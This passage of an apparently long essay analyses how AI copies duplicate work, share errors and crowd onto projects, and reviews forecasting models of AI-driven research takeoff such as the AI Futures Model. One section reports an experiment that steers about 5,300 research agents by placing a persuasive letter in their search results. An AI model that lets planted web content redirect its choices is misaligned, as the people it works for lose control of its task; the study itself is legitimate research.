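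About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years toward later stages, such as experiments and data collection.

One reading is that testing capacity is now the scarce input. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) takes a similar view, calling the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. Another reading is that a longer queue makes it more valuable to choose well from it. DeepTech gives an example that helps to compare them. A research group used to come up with 10 ideas a month and could test 8. With AI it comes up with 100 and can test 10. Suppose that 2 of the original 10 ideas were useful. What happens next depends on the quality of the other 90:

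| Situation | Useful ideas found at random | Found by a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ideas, 8 tests | 1.6 | 2 |
| 100 ideas, the new ones as good as the old, 10 tests | 2 | 10 |
| The same 100 ideas, 20 tests | 4 | 20 |
| 100 ideas, the new ones all useless, 10 tests | 0.2 | 2 |
| The same 100 ideas, 20 tests | 0.4 | 2 |

Before AI, the group tested nearly every idea, so judgment hardly mattered. With 100 ideas, a perfect judge finds five times as many useful ones as random choice if the new ideas are as good as the old, and ten times as many if the new ideas are useless. The second reading therefore holds in both cases, but the first depends on the quality of the new ideas. Doubling the number of tests doubles the perfect judge's finds if the new ideas are good and adds nothing if they are useless. If they are useless, a group that picks at random finds far fewer useful ideas than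 it did before AI.

The survey can't settle which case is closer to the truth. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the team didn't look at the quality of the hypotheses, though many seemed worth considering. The share of tested hypotheses that now succeed would be useful evidence. If that share has risen as the queue has grown, scientists are probably choosing well from the larger set.

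Some of the other answers suggest that the problem is not simply a shortage of testing capacity. DeepTech reports that physical experiments and data collection were the most common main constraint, but only 24% of the scientists named them, or 30% in the physical sciences and engineering. Part of the new burden is checking what the AI produced. In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), Codreanu says that 46% of those who save time with AI spend over a quarter of the saved time on such checks. Some of this checking is laboratory work, but some of it requires an expert to read code or a proof and decide whether to believe it.

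All of these figures are scientists' own estimates. Hall adds that the respondents came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. The survey also doesn't show that AI caused the backlogs, which could have grown because of tight budgets or broken instruments.

Most worryingly, nearly half of the scientists surveyed said that AI pushed them toward safer, more incremental projects, where data are plentiful and results are easy to check, although over 60% said that it had broadened their research or made it more ambitious. DeepTech compares the push toward safer projects to looking for lost keys under a streetlight. If a few ideas are worth far more than the rest, a laboratory that chooses projects this way could succeed more often and still discover less.

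## What extra copies add when they choose alike

If AI advice draws many scientists toward the same well-lit problems, copies of a single AI system should bunch together even more, since they share their training and often their instructions. The objection holds that copies with poor judgment mostly add waste. Three different things could cause that waste:

- Duplication: copies do work that another copy has already done.
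- Shared errors: copies misjudge the same ideas in the same way, so asking more of them doesn't help.
- Crowding: copies prefer the same projects. This can happen even if their judgment is excellent, because 120 copies that all correctly identify the best project will all work on it.

### Duplicated work

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, allows for duplication in his models of economic growth with an exponent, λ (lambda). In these models, *L* researchers achieve as much as

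*L*^λ

researchers who never overlap. If λ is 1, nobody duplicates anything. If λ is 0.5, 100 researchers count as 10, and hiring another 100 adds only about 4 more. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect.

AI agents seem to step on each other's toes about as much as people do. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, describes an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord of swarms, meaning groups of AI agents that work on a task in parallel. Ord found that using ten times as many agents achieves only as much as giving one agent 3 to 5 times as many tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. That puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7, a range that makes a big difference for large numbers of copies:

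| Copies | Effective number if λ = 0.5 | Effective number if λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 630 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 16,000 |

Ord thinks the main benefit of a swarm is speed. In one comparison, four agents together needed about twice as many tokens as a single agent to perform equally well. Each of the four therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so the swarm could in theory finish in half the time. Ord had hoped λ would be lower, because a lower λ would make a runaway process of AI improving AI less likely.

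Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is more pessimistic. Naam agrees that parallel agents save time, but argues that their advantage on harder problems often shrinks very quickly and may stop growing. If so, a constant λ is the wrong model, because it implies that every tenfold increase in copies multiplies their output by the same factor. Naam also points out that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher while running only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. A power law fitted to those figures would have an exponent of about 0.1. But tokens aren't copies, and many may have gone to work other than experiments. A shortage of computing power for experiments would also produce a low exponent, however well the agents divided their work.

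Neither estimate is very informative about a million agents. Naam extrapolates to a billion but admits that the data are more limited than one would like. According to the introduction to his essay, many people credit a large swarm with a striking success on a hard problem, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But mathematics should suit swarms unusually well, because failed attempts at a proof waste few resources.

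A model with λ can also overstate how fast research can go, because it implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast, however small λ is. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible and gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because somebody has to identify the improvements and then put them in place. Similarly, if one experiment depends on the result of another that takes a week, a thousand extra copies still have to wait a week.

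### Errors that copies share

The average of many people's guesses is often better than a typical guess, because averaging removes errors that differ between judges. Copies of an AI system cost little to poll, but voting might make up for their poor taste only where their errors differ.

Suppose each of *n* copies scores a research idea, every score has an error with variance 1, and the errors of any two copies correlate at *c*. The average of the scores then has an error variance of

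*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*

If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging 100 copies reduces the error variance from 1 to about 0.80, and averaging a million would barely reduce it further. Averaging 100 judges with independent errors would reduce it to 0.01. Even unlimited copies would reduce the variance only as much as 1.25 independent judges.

The earlier bell-curve example with 100 proposals shows what this means for choosing projects, if the laboratory runs the one with the highest average score:

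| Judges | Error variance | Correlation between score and value | Expected value of the chosen proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1 | 0.71 | 1.8 |
| 100 copies, errors correlated at 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.9 |
| 3 different models, errors correlated at 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 2.0 |
| 100 judges with independent errors | 0.01 | 0.995 | 2.5 |

The correlations of 0.8 and 0.3 are invented, and real ones will vary by field and model. But if they are even roughly right, a laboratory gains more from two more models than from 99 more copies.

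Agreement between copies can also create false confidence. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that AI reviewers with the same training have the same gaps in their reasoning, so when they agree, they may all be wrong in the same way. A laboratory that treated 100 matching scores as independent would think its estimate ten times as precise as a single score, when it is only about 12% more precise.

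Experiments can expose a shared error because their results don't depend on what the copies believe. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents reviewed one another's studies, and concludes that the agents checked reliably when they ran the code. Most of those studies involved small language models, so checking a result was cheap. A laboratory can't settle many disagreements this way when each trial costs millions.

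### Crowding onto the same projects

In the Averroes Labs study *Many agents, few projects*, 120 AI agents each chose their own AI safety project. Fantl (2026) reports in *Dear autonomous researcher* that their choices overlapped about as much as if they had been spread evenly over 60 projects. With a weighted random draw, the equivalent number of projects rose to about 890.

These numbers are best read as a measure of how often two agents choose the same project, since 120 agents can't occupy 890 projects. If each agent were equally likely to choose any of 60 projects, two agents would have a 1 in 60 chance of choosing the same one, so about 119 of the 7,140 possible pairs would match. With 890 projects, only about 8 pairs would.

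Crowding slightly reduces the number of different projects covered when there are only a few agents, and reduces it much more when there are thousands. If each agent picks independently and every project is equally likely, 120 agents cover about 52 different projects from a pool of 60, or about 112 from a pool of 890. The larger pool therefore roughly doubles the number of projects that somebody works on. With 10,000 agents, it would multiply that number by about 15, because the agents would cover nearly everything in either pool.

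The draw works as follows:

1. The agent divides its field into 5 to 10 options and lists two or three example projects under each.
2. It gives each option a weight for how much promising work it contains, ignoring how crowded the option seems.
3. It draws one option with a real random number generator, so that options with higher weights are more likely to come up.
4. It divides the chosen option into narrower ones and repeats the process until it reaches a single question that it could test with a first experiment.

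The random number generator matters, because agents that listed their options and then took their favorite did not clearly vary more in their choices than agents with no help. Artificial Wasteland's *The Same Dice*, a small self-published experiment from November 2026, shows how hard it is for copies to differ on purpose. Forty copies of one Claude model, asked for a number from 1 to 100, all answered 37. When asked for a number that few others would choose, 18 of the 40 answered 60, because they had all used the same session identifier as a source of randomness. Copies with a private token or access to a computer's random numbers matched each other about as often as expected by chance.

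Fantl's team then looked for a way to get agents to use the draw without being instructed to. They wrote a public letter recommending it and put a link in the search results of about 5,300 agents. The agents ran on six Claude and GPT models and were asked to find a research direction. Over about 50 versions, the team recorded how many agents opened the letter and carried out the draw.

The letter's title mattered most, and offering advice worked much better than giving an order. When the title told agents to draw their project at random, 4 of 20 GPT-6 Astra agents used the draw. When the team changed only the title, so that it offered help with choosing a good project while many other agents are choosing too, 15 of 16 did. Asking agents to pass the letter on to other agents reduced use among Claude Opus agents from 56 of 105 to 29 of 105. The agents' task also made a big difference, since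 none of 221 OpenAI agents doing a literature review opened the letter.

These results show that a web page can persuade some agents to choose differently, but the team didn't test whether those agents then did better research. The best rates are probably also a little too high, because the team compared dozens of versions, some on fewer than 20 agents, and the top result in a comparison like that is usually partly luck.

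Fantl's team also couldn't measure how much value is lost when the draw sends an agent to a project it rates below its favorite. The coverage figures above give a rough break-even point. If a second agent on a project adds nothing, 120 agents do better with the draw as long as the average project it selects is worth at least 46% as much as the average project they would have chosen freely. That seems easy to achieve if projects are fairly similar in value. If one project is worth a hundred times the rest, it may be better to have many agents on it, especially if they try different approaches. Repeating a project also has some value when results are noisy.

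Human researchers crowd together too. According to Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026), Lu, Evans and others studied computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 and suggest that major AI breakthroughs draw so many researchers to the winning approach that fewer kinds of ideas remain for the next discovery. But according to Fantl's letter, people spread out far more than agents do. Tang and Yang report a similar result in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, for which they generated 37,802 research ideas with six language models and four agent frameworks. According to Clauday's *A new paper says AI research agents make science narrower, not broader*, the AI ideas were more tightly clustered than human papers from the same research areas and closer to the literature the agents had started from.

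### What coordination can repair

A laboratory that runs its own agents can assign each one a direction instead of having to persuade it. Anthropic does this when it searches for software vulnerabilities, pointing each agent at a particular codebase or file. It also gave its automated researchers varied starting directions. Assignment works well when a field has obvious parts, as a codebase does. An open-ended research field doesn't, so someone with taste has to divide it up.

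Restarting agents can help within a single problem. Papailiopoulos (2026) found in *Fork-and-Flush* that independent runs of the same agent on the same task often level off at quite different scores, and that much more computing time doesn't close the gap. Each run seems to get stuck in one region of possible solutions, an "idea basin". The paper's remedy is to periodically split a run into several parallel ones, which keep the files produced so far but start with an empty conversation history. After a fixed period, only the highest-scoring run continues.

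On 13 long research and engineering tasks, this method scored 66.0% higher than a single run and 44.4% higher than the best of several independent runs, with the same total computing power. By those figures, the best independent run beat the single run by only about 15%, so most of the benefit came from how the method organized the copies. But the method needs a score to tell which run is ahead, and nobody has such a score for whether a research question is worth asking.

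Shared records of failures would prevent another kind of duplication, in which each copy tries an idea that others have already found useless. Rzhetsky and colleagues (2015) studied a version of this problem in human science in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*. They modeled knowledge as a network and research as a series of experiments that uncover it, then used millions of biomedical articles from 30 years to infer how scientists choose experiments. The scientists chose conservatively, mostly exploring around molecules already known to be important. That strategy suits a career that depends on steady results, but in simulations of mature fields it was much less efficient than the alternatives. Taking more risks and publishing failed experiments would have sped up discovery.

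AI agents could adopt both changes more easily than people can. An agent has no career to protect, so a laboratory could assign a thousand of them to long shots, and each could log its failures automatically. Long shots still use up trials, so somebody has to decide how many to fund. In a proposal Clark also describes, Google DeepMind researchers would let AI scientists compete for scarce experiments in a market. A market could stop two agents from paying for the same experiment, but agents with the same misconceptions would overbid for the same bad ones.

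Sharing records doesn't necessarily make agents more inventive. In the project that Maier describes, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories shared a preprint server for twelve weeks and exchanged about 9,500 messages in chat rooms they had set up themselves. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Yet the agents produced few new ideas. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) also reports rigorous research that still needed human guidance. The agents communicated a lot, but about two thirds of them ran on Claude models, so they were less varied than one would expect from their number.

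Copies can't fix a shared blind spot by communicating. Suppose that in the laboratory with 1,000 ideas, 20 of them useful, and money for 50 trials, 10% of the ideas the copies choose are useful, but they all wrongly dismiss a group of 200 ideas that contains 8 of the useful ones. If the copies crowd onto the same ideas, so that the 50 trials test only 20 different ones, the laboratory finds 2 useful ideas. If they coordinate and test 50 different ideas, it finds 5. But even with money for 800 trials, perfectly coordinated copies would find only 12 useful ideas, because none of them would propose the other 8. Fantl's draw has the same limit, since an agent can't draw an option it never listed.

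Adding other models or human researchers would help if they have different blind spots. Tang and Yang's results suggest that switching models may not be enough, because the narrowing appeared consistently across their experiments. A laboratory can also look for blind spots by spending some trials on ideas that its copies rate poorly. If it used 5 of its 50 trials on ideas picked at random from the full list, it would expect about 4.6 finds instead of 5. On average, only one of those five trials would fall among the 200 dismissed ideas, so the laboratory would need many rounds to learn that 4% of them are useful, twice the rate for the whole list.

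## The AI Futures Model: taste as a multiplier on experiments

Shared blind spots and duplicated work limit what extra AI copies can add, so anyone forecasting how fast AI will speed up its own development has to estimate those limits. In December 2025, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model, the most developed model that treats taste as a separate quantity. It replaced the calculations behind AI 2027, the group's April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years.

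### The AI 2027 estimates

For that scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, divided AI research into experiment selection and implementation. Selection, roughly what taste means here, is coming up with ideas for experiments, ranking them and interpreting the results. Implementation, or execution, is coding, running and monitoring experiments. They expected AI to master implementation first, because examples of code are plentiful and it is easier to check whether code works than whether an experiment was worth running.

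They then imagined a "superhuman coder", an AI that matches a company's best programmer, works 30 times faster and runs in 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers. They guessed that it would make the coding part of research about 100 times faster but speed up progress as a whole only about 5 times. (A company that progresses five times as fast makes in one week the improvements in algorithms that would take it five weeks without AI.)

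The gap is so large because the company's researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to do next. Once coding takes almost no time, further gains have to come from making better use of the same computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland put rough ranges on five effects:

| Effect of superhuman coders | Multiplies progress by |
|---|---|
| The top project can use most of the computing power, because its next experiment is always ready | 1.5 to 3 |
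| Projects find ways to run smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 |
| Coders catch bugs early and stop experiments once the answer is clear | 1.2 to 2 |
| Experiments test more things at once | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| The copies share blind spots | 0.8 to 1 |

Together these come to about 5.8, which they lowered to 5.

Their next milestone was an AI as good as the best human researcher at everything, including taste, with the same advantages in speed and numbers. They estimated that it would speed up progress about 25 times, mainly from the following steps:

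1. Everyone at the company works 30 times faster, but the computing power stays the same. Each hour of thought then comes with a thirtieth of the compute, which they estimated would cut its productivity to 22%. The net gain is about 7 times.
2. Having 30 times as many workers multiplies progress by another 3.
3. Making all of them as good as the best researcher multiplies it by 2.5.
4. The loss of diversity roughly halves the total, which leaves about 26.

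The 22% comes from assuming that a tenfold cut in compute lowers the pace of research to 40%. Extending that assumption to a thirtyfold cut gives 26%, not 22%, so the first step should be nearly 8. The error hardly matters, since the 90% range for the total was 8 to 139.

The difference between 5 and 25 does not measure the value of taste, because the better AI also thinks faster than the human researchers it replaces. Only the factor of 2.5 represents higher ability. The two figures also come from different methods. When Kokotajlo and Lifland extended the list of separate effects to the AI researcher, they got 417, which they rejected as too high. They acknowledge that this result casts some doubt on the 5 as well.

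Their most direct evidence about taste was a survey of eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The median respondent thought research would go 6.25 times faster if everyone in the company matched its best people than if everyone matched its median employee. For better experiment selection alone, the median estimate was 3.25 times faster. Respondents were comparing two imaginary companies, and nobody has measured the difference in a real one.

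Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that bottlenecks don't limit the gains from taste in the usual way, because choosing experiments that are three times as valuable triples progress without shortening any step. They also thought taste could rise at least 1,000-fold above the best humans before reaching its limits. Their scenario depended heavily on that belief, because they expected sharply diminishing returns from everything else.

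Lifland had earlier tried to model the choice of experiments itself. *Pseudocode for the model*, which appears to describe a program that Lifland wrote in early 2024, starts with a pool of 10,000 possible experiments that differ in value and in the time they take. A team with taste *T* draws *T* experiments at random and runs the one with the largest expected gain per week of staff time. The value of taste therefore depends on the pool. If all the experiments are about equally good, a team with a taste of 100 does barely better than a team with a taste of 1. The AI Futures Model instead defines taste by the value a team gets from each experiment, without modeling a pool, so doubling taste doubles progress by definition.

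### How labor and compute produce experiments

The AI Futures Model measures AI capability by effective compute, *E*, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, *S*. Better software lets a company train an equally capable model with less training compute.

The model first calculates how much coding labor the company has. It treats coding as a range of tasks that substitute poorly for one another, so the tasks AI can't yet do limit the total. With the model's default settings, if AI does half the tasks at negligible cost and all the human coders move to the other half, total coding labor rises by a factor of about 2.8. If AI does 90%, it rises by a factor of about 32. The model then discounts this figure for the difficulty of working in parallel, with λ at about 0.5.

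Experiment throughput, *X*, is how much experimental work the company completes per unit of time. It depends on discounted coding labor, *L*, and experiment compute, *C*:

*X* = (*α* × *C*^(0.65*ρ*) + (1 − *α*) × *L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Here *C* and *L* are multiples of their starting levels, and *α* sets the relative weight of compute. The exponent 0.65 means extra compute has diminishing returns. The substitution parameter *ρ* (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other. If it were 1, a company could make up for any shortage of compute with enough coders. The model's median value is about −0.155, which makes labor and compute slight complements. With any negative value, unlimited coding labor can raise throughput only to a ceiling set by the compute term, because *L*^*ρ* shrinks to zero as *L* grows.

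The height of that ceiling is very uncertain. The developers' 90% range for how much unlimited coding labor would speed up research runs from 2 to 201 times. Setting *α* to 0.63 puts the ceiling at about 20, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, and gives these results:

| Change from the starting point | Experiment throughput |
|---|---|
| 100 times the coding labor | 2.1 times |
| 10,000 times the coding labor | 3.9 times |
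| 1,000,000 times the coding labor | 6.0 times |
| Unlimited coding labor | about 20 times |
| 100 times the experiment compute | 5.6 times |
| 100 times both | 15 times |

With the same *α*, a tenfold cut in compute leaves 37% of the throughput, close to the 40% that Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed for AI 2027. So 0.63 is probably a reasonable value here, though the model's simulations also use many others.

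### Taste as a number

Multiplying throughput by the company's taste, *T*, gives its research effort:

*R* = *T* × *X*

At the starting point in the table, doubling the number of coders raises research effort by about 13%, doubling experiment compute raises it by about 32%, and doubling taste raises it by 100%. The model can show what follows if taste matters this much, but it isn't evidence that taste does, because the developers chose to make taste a multiplier.

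Human taste follows a lognormal distribution, so its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has a taste of 3.7. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by about 1.5. Taste is about 1.7 at the 90th percentile and about 2.0 at the 95th.

That is very close to the spread of *Q* that Sinatra and colleagues found among physicists, but this is only mildly reassuring, because *Q* reflects much more than taste.

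The model rates an AI's taste in standard deviations above the median human researcher. This rating rises by the same amount each time effective compute doubles, and since each standard deviation multiplies taste by a fixed factor, taste grows as a power of effective compute:

*T* ∝ *E*^*m*

The exponent *m* is the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles once. With Lifland's original median settings, *m* was 0.248, so a tenfold increase in effective compute multiplied taste by about 1.8. Raising taste to 3.7 times the median researcher's level took about a 200-fold increase in effective compute.

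### When AI replaces the weaker researchers

Each AI replaces the people whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average over everyone doing research. Suppose a company has five researchers with tastes of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.3 and 2.0, which average 1.14. If an AI with a taste of 1.0 takes over the two weakest researchers' positions, the average rises to 1.26. Research effort rises by about 11%, even though the AI is no better than the company's middle researcher.

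The same calculation for a large company with the model's distribution of human taste gives:

| AI's taste | Average taste at the company | Gain over having no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.09 | none |
| 0.58 (10th percentile of humans) | 1.10 | 1% |
| 1.0 (median) | 1.23 | 12% |
| 1.7 (90th percentile) | 1.76 | 61% |
| 3.7 (99.9th percentile) | 3.70 | 238% |

The average starts above 1 because a lognormal distribution has a long upper tail. It rises slowly while AI replaces the weakest researchers and quickly once AI is better than most of them. This pattern depends on the AI filling the positions of the people it replaces. If the average covered only the people who stayed, it would jump to about 1.45 when the AI reached the human median, and the slow start would disappear.

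The middle of the table is most relevant to the objection about cheap labor. An AI with an ordinary researcher's taste improves the company's choices by only about an eighth, so it contributes mostly execution. An AI with the taste of the best researcher in a thousand more than triples research effort with no additional experiments.

### The taste-only singularity

Research effort improves software, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The model uses an equation that economists associate with Charles Jones:

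d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1 − *β*) × *R*

If *β* (beta) were zero, a constant research effort would keep software efficiency growing at a constant percentage rate. Under Lifland's median settings, *β* is about 0.315, so each time software efficiency doubles, the same effort produces about 20% slower growth. A company has to increase its research effort by about 24% per doubling to keep the growth rate steady.

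Better software also raises effective compute, which raises the AI's taste, which raises research effort. To see whether this loop can sustain itself, suppose that training compute and experiment throughput stay fixed and that AI has already replaced all the human researchers. Then *E* rises only with *S*, so taste is proportional to *S*^*m*. Research effort is proportional to taste, so it is proportional to *S*^*m* too. Putting this into the equation gives

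d*S*/d*t* ∝ *S*^(1 − *β*) × *S*^*m* = *S*^(1 + *m* − *β*)

and dividing both sides by *S* gives the percentage growth rate:

(d*S*/d*t*)/*S* ∝ *S*^(*m* − *β*)

If *m* is greater than *β*, growth speeds up as software improves. The developers call this a taste-only singularity, because taste alone is enough to cause the speedup. If *m* is less than *β*, software still improves, but more and more slowly.

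With an *m* of 0.248, each doubling of software efficiency raises taste by about 19%, short of the 24% needed to keep up. With an *m* of 0.4, an invented value, it raises taste by 32%, which is more than enough. The time needed to double taste changes by a factor of 2^(*β*/*m* − 1) each time. If the first doubling takes a year, the two cases go as follows:

| Doubling of taste | Years needed if *m* = 0.248 | Years needed if *m* = 0.4 |
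|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Second | 1.2 | 0.86 |
| Third | 1.5 | 0.74 |
| Fourth | 1.8 | 0.64 |
| Fifth | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| Total for five | 7.5 | 3.8 |

If the pattern for an *m* of 0.4 continued forever, taste would become infinite after about 7.3 years. That can't happen, and the full model includes limits on taste that slow growth well before then. In practice, the condition determines whether the early doublings speed up or slow down.

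In the developers' simulations with Lifland's settings, 38% of runs had a taste-only singularity. In 17% of them, each doubling took less than 70% as long as the one before, which is at least as aggressive as AI 2027's median case. The new model's median case is slower mainly because the developers now expect AI taste to improve more slowly.

A takeoff can be fast without a taste-only singularity because experiment compute and coding labor also keep growing. In the middle simulation, going from fully automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, took about five years. Lifland and Kokotajlo both expected a faster takeoff than their model predicted, with medians of 2 and 1.5 years respectively. Lifland's main reasons were that the model leaves out the automation of chip design and production, and that a company with abundant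 AI labor could switch to research that needs less compute.

### Where the numbers come from

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model. The model's developers say that only some of them are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses.

The model's estimate of how much taste varies among humans draws on a survey of just 12 people. The developers based the rate at which AI taste improves on how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on other measures, which assumes that taste will behave like those other skills. If taste is hard to learn because feedback is slow, as Nanda thinks, AI could cross the human range more slowly in taste than in those skills. The throughput settings come partly from asking how much research would speed up or slow down with very different amounts of compute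 or labor, conditions that nobody has observed at a leading AI company.

The developers also have to guess how good an AI's taste will be when it first automates coding. With the default settings, AI reaches the taste of a median researcher at an AI company at about the point where it makes coding ten times faster. Kokotajlo checked this against intuition and thought it sounded about right.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid 2028. The project updated the model again in August 2026, this time changing the taste parameters. Lifland had seen early results from P-Zero Research's test of research taste and concluded that AI taste was improving faster than expected. Brendan Halstead, another of the model's developers, gave his first set of estimates, which were influenced by the same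 results. Kokotajlo's estimates were already high enough to need no change.

The update gives each forecaster's slope, which measures how fast AI taste rises through the human range, and the ratio of top to median human taste. In the model, *m* is proportional to the slope multiplied by the logarithm of that ratio. Scaling up from Lifland's original 0.248 gives a rough idea of what the new estimates imply:

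| Estimates | Slope | Top-to-median ratio | Implied *m* | Each doubling of taste takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, original | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 21% longer than the last |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 | 7% longer |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 | 8% less time |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 0.38 | 11% less time |

The last two columns assume that *β* is still 0.315 for everyone and that nothing else affecting *m* has changed, so they aren't the forecasters' own figures. But they show how close the median estimates are to the threshold. The three forecasters built the same model and differ only modestly about two hard-to-measure quantities, yet their estimates fall on both sides of it.

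The August update also made takeoff somewhat slower. The earlier version let better algorithms raise the AI's ability immediately, but a company has to train a new model before it benefits from them. The new version simulates that training. So even if *m* exceeds *β*, an AI can't improve its own taste faster than the company can train its successors.

### Kwa's criticisms and the replies

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, which measures AI capabilities, visited the AI Futures Project's office and then published a summary of the model and a list of his doubts about it, several of which concern taste.

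Kwa suspects that averaging understates the importance of leaders. Under averaging, the top 0.3% of researchers, with a taste of about 3.7, account for only about 1% of a company's total taste, but in practice they may decide what hundreds of other people work on. The developers replied that they had meant to replace the average but ran out of time. A realistic version would have to track how much experiment compute each person and AI controls, which they thought would be quite complicated. They added that the model leaves out the possibility that people and AI systems choose better together than either would alone.

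Suppose one person with a taste of 3.7 chose every experiment at a company. The company's taste would then be 3.7 instead of 1.09. An AI with median taste would not improve the choices, and neither would an AI with a taste of 3.7, but under the averaging rule the latter would more than triple research effort. Real companies are somewhere in between, because leaders set directions but other people choose most individual experiments. So the model probably exaggerates how much AI taste will add before it passes the best humans. The condition for a taste-only singularity does not change, because it depends on how fast AI taste improves after that point.

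Kwa also questions the extrapolation far above the human range. If three standard deviations multiply taste by 3.7, nine should multiply it by 3.7³, or about 50, but Kwa has no idea whether someone nine standard deviations above the median would find ideas 50 times better. The same doubt applies to the model's "superintelligent AI researcher" milestone, defined as an AI whose lead over the best human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one. Such an AI's taste would also be about 50 times the median.

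The developers answered that the model's limits on taste make growth slower than exponential in practice, and that an exponential is a good approximation around the human range. They cited their 12-person survey but urged great caution in relying on it. If taste is lognormal, each standard deviation should bring the same proportional gain near the top as nearer the middle. To check this, they divided the gain per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top researcher by the gain per standard deviation between the median and the top researcher. The median ratio was 1.01 if the top researcher is the best of 1,000 people and 0.95 if the best of 100, both very close to the 1 expected under a lognormal distribution.

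Those 12 opinions give limited support to the lognormal shape among people, but they are not evidence about nine standard deviations, since no human researcher is anywhere near that good. Taste might have a ceiling not far above the best humans if the value of an experiment depends mostly on facts that nobody can know before running it. Or an AI that has read every paper and remembers every failed run might see possibilities that no human would. How far taste can exceed the best humans matters enormously for a taste-only singularity, but it has little bearing on whether AI can soon match a good researcher.

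Kwa also has doubts about throughput, because the settings reflect estimates for human researchers. A superhuman AI might learn to run experiments with less compute, or coordinate well enough to lose less by working in parallel. The developers agreed that AI labor should ideally have its own parallel penalties. Kwa wasn't sure whether running cheaper experiments would really differ from having better taste. The two do differ in the formula, where halving the compute that every experiment needs is like doubling experiment compute. That raises research effort by only about 32% at the starting point used above, while doubling taste raises it by 100%. But the two would be hard to separate in a test of taste that counts how much compute a researcher needs.

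Finally, Kwa suggests that coding and taste may be two ends of one continuum, from small tasks to large ones. A coding agent that decides how similar two documents must be before it deletes one is making a small research decision. A scientist who plans a two-year program makes many such decisions on a much larger scale. If coding and taste differ mainly in scale, an AI that can handle longer and longer coding projects should also acquire taste.

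The developers have partly allowed for this. In their simulations, settings that make coding skill improve quickly tend to go with ones that make taste improve quickly. Halstead reasoned similarly in the August update, treating signs of human-level taste as a reason to expect human-level coding sooner. Even in AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already match the best researchers or come very close. They suggested that great engineers and great scientists might share an ability to make plans and notice when they are stuck, and differ mainly in what they know. If so, a company that had fully automated its coding would have cheap labor without good judgment only briefly.

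## Other models: taste as experience, or no separate taste at all

In the AI Futures Model, an AI's taste rises with its general capability, regardless of what research it has done. Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, thinks taste comes mainly from experience in a particular field. Sourbut treats it as a stock that a researcher or team builds up by observing experiments, and that loses value as the field moves on.

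### Taste as a stock of experience

Like Nanda, Sourbut thinks people learn taste from examples, but puts more weight on how they lose it. People forget, and old intuitions stop applying. Someone who knew which changes helped a small language model in 2020 may guess badly about a large one today.

The following equation is an illustration of the idea rather than Sourbut's own:

d*T*/d*t* = *a* × *n* − *δ* × *T*

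Here *T* is taste, *n* is the number of experiments a team observes each year, *a* is the taste it gains from each one, and *δ* (delta) is the share of its taste it loses each year. Taste levels off at *a* × *n*/*δ*, where gains and losses balance.

Suppose a team's taste has settled at 1, the team loses 20% of its taste each year, and it then triples its number of experiments. If progress is the number of experiments times taste, progress triples at once. Because the added experiments also improve the team's judgment, taste then climbs toward 3, getting halfway there in about three and a half years. Progress eventually becomes nine times as fast as it was at the start.

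That assumes a fixed rate of loss. If taste goes stale because the frontier moves, a team that makes faster progress also makes its own intuitions obsolete faster. The right-hand column below shows what happens if the rate of loss is proportional to progress:

| Change | Fixed loss of 20% a year | Loss proportional to progress |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as many experiments | taste 3, progress 9 times as fast | taste 1, progress 3 times as fast |
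| Twice as much learned from each experiment | taste 2, progress 2 times as fast | taste 1.4, progress 1.4 times as fast |
| Taste raised once from 1 to 2 by reading | half the gain gone in 3.5 years | half the gain gone in 1.3 years |

In the right-hand column, running more experiments doesn't raise taste in the long run; only learning more from each one does. Sourbut considers the speed of this loss one of the big unknowns.

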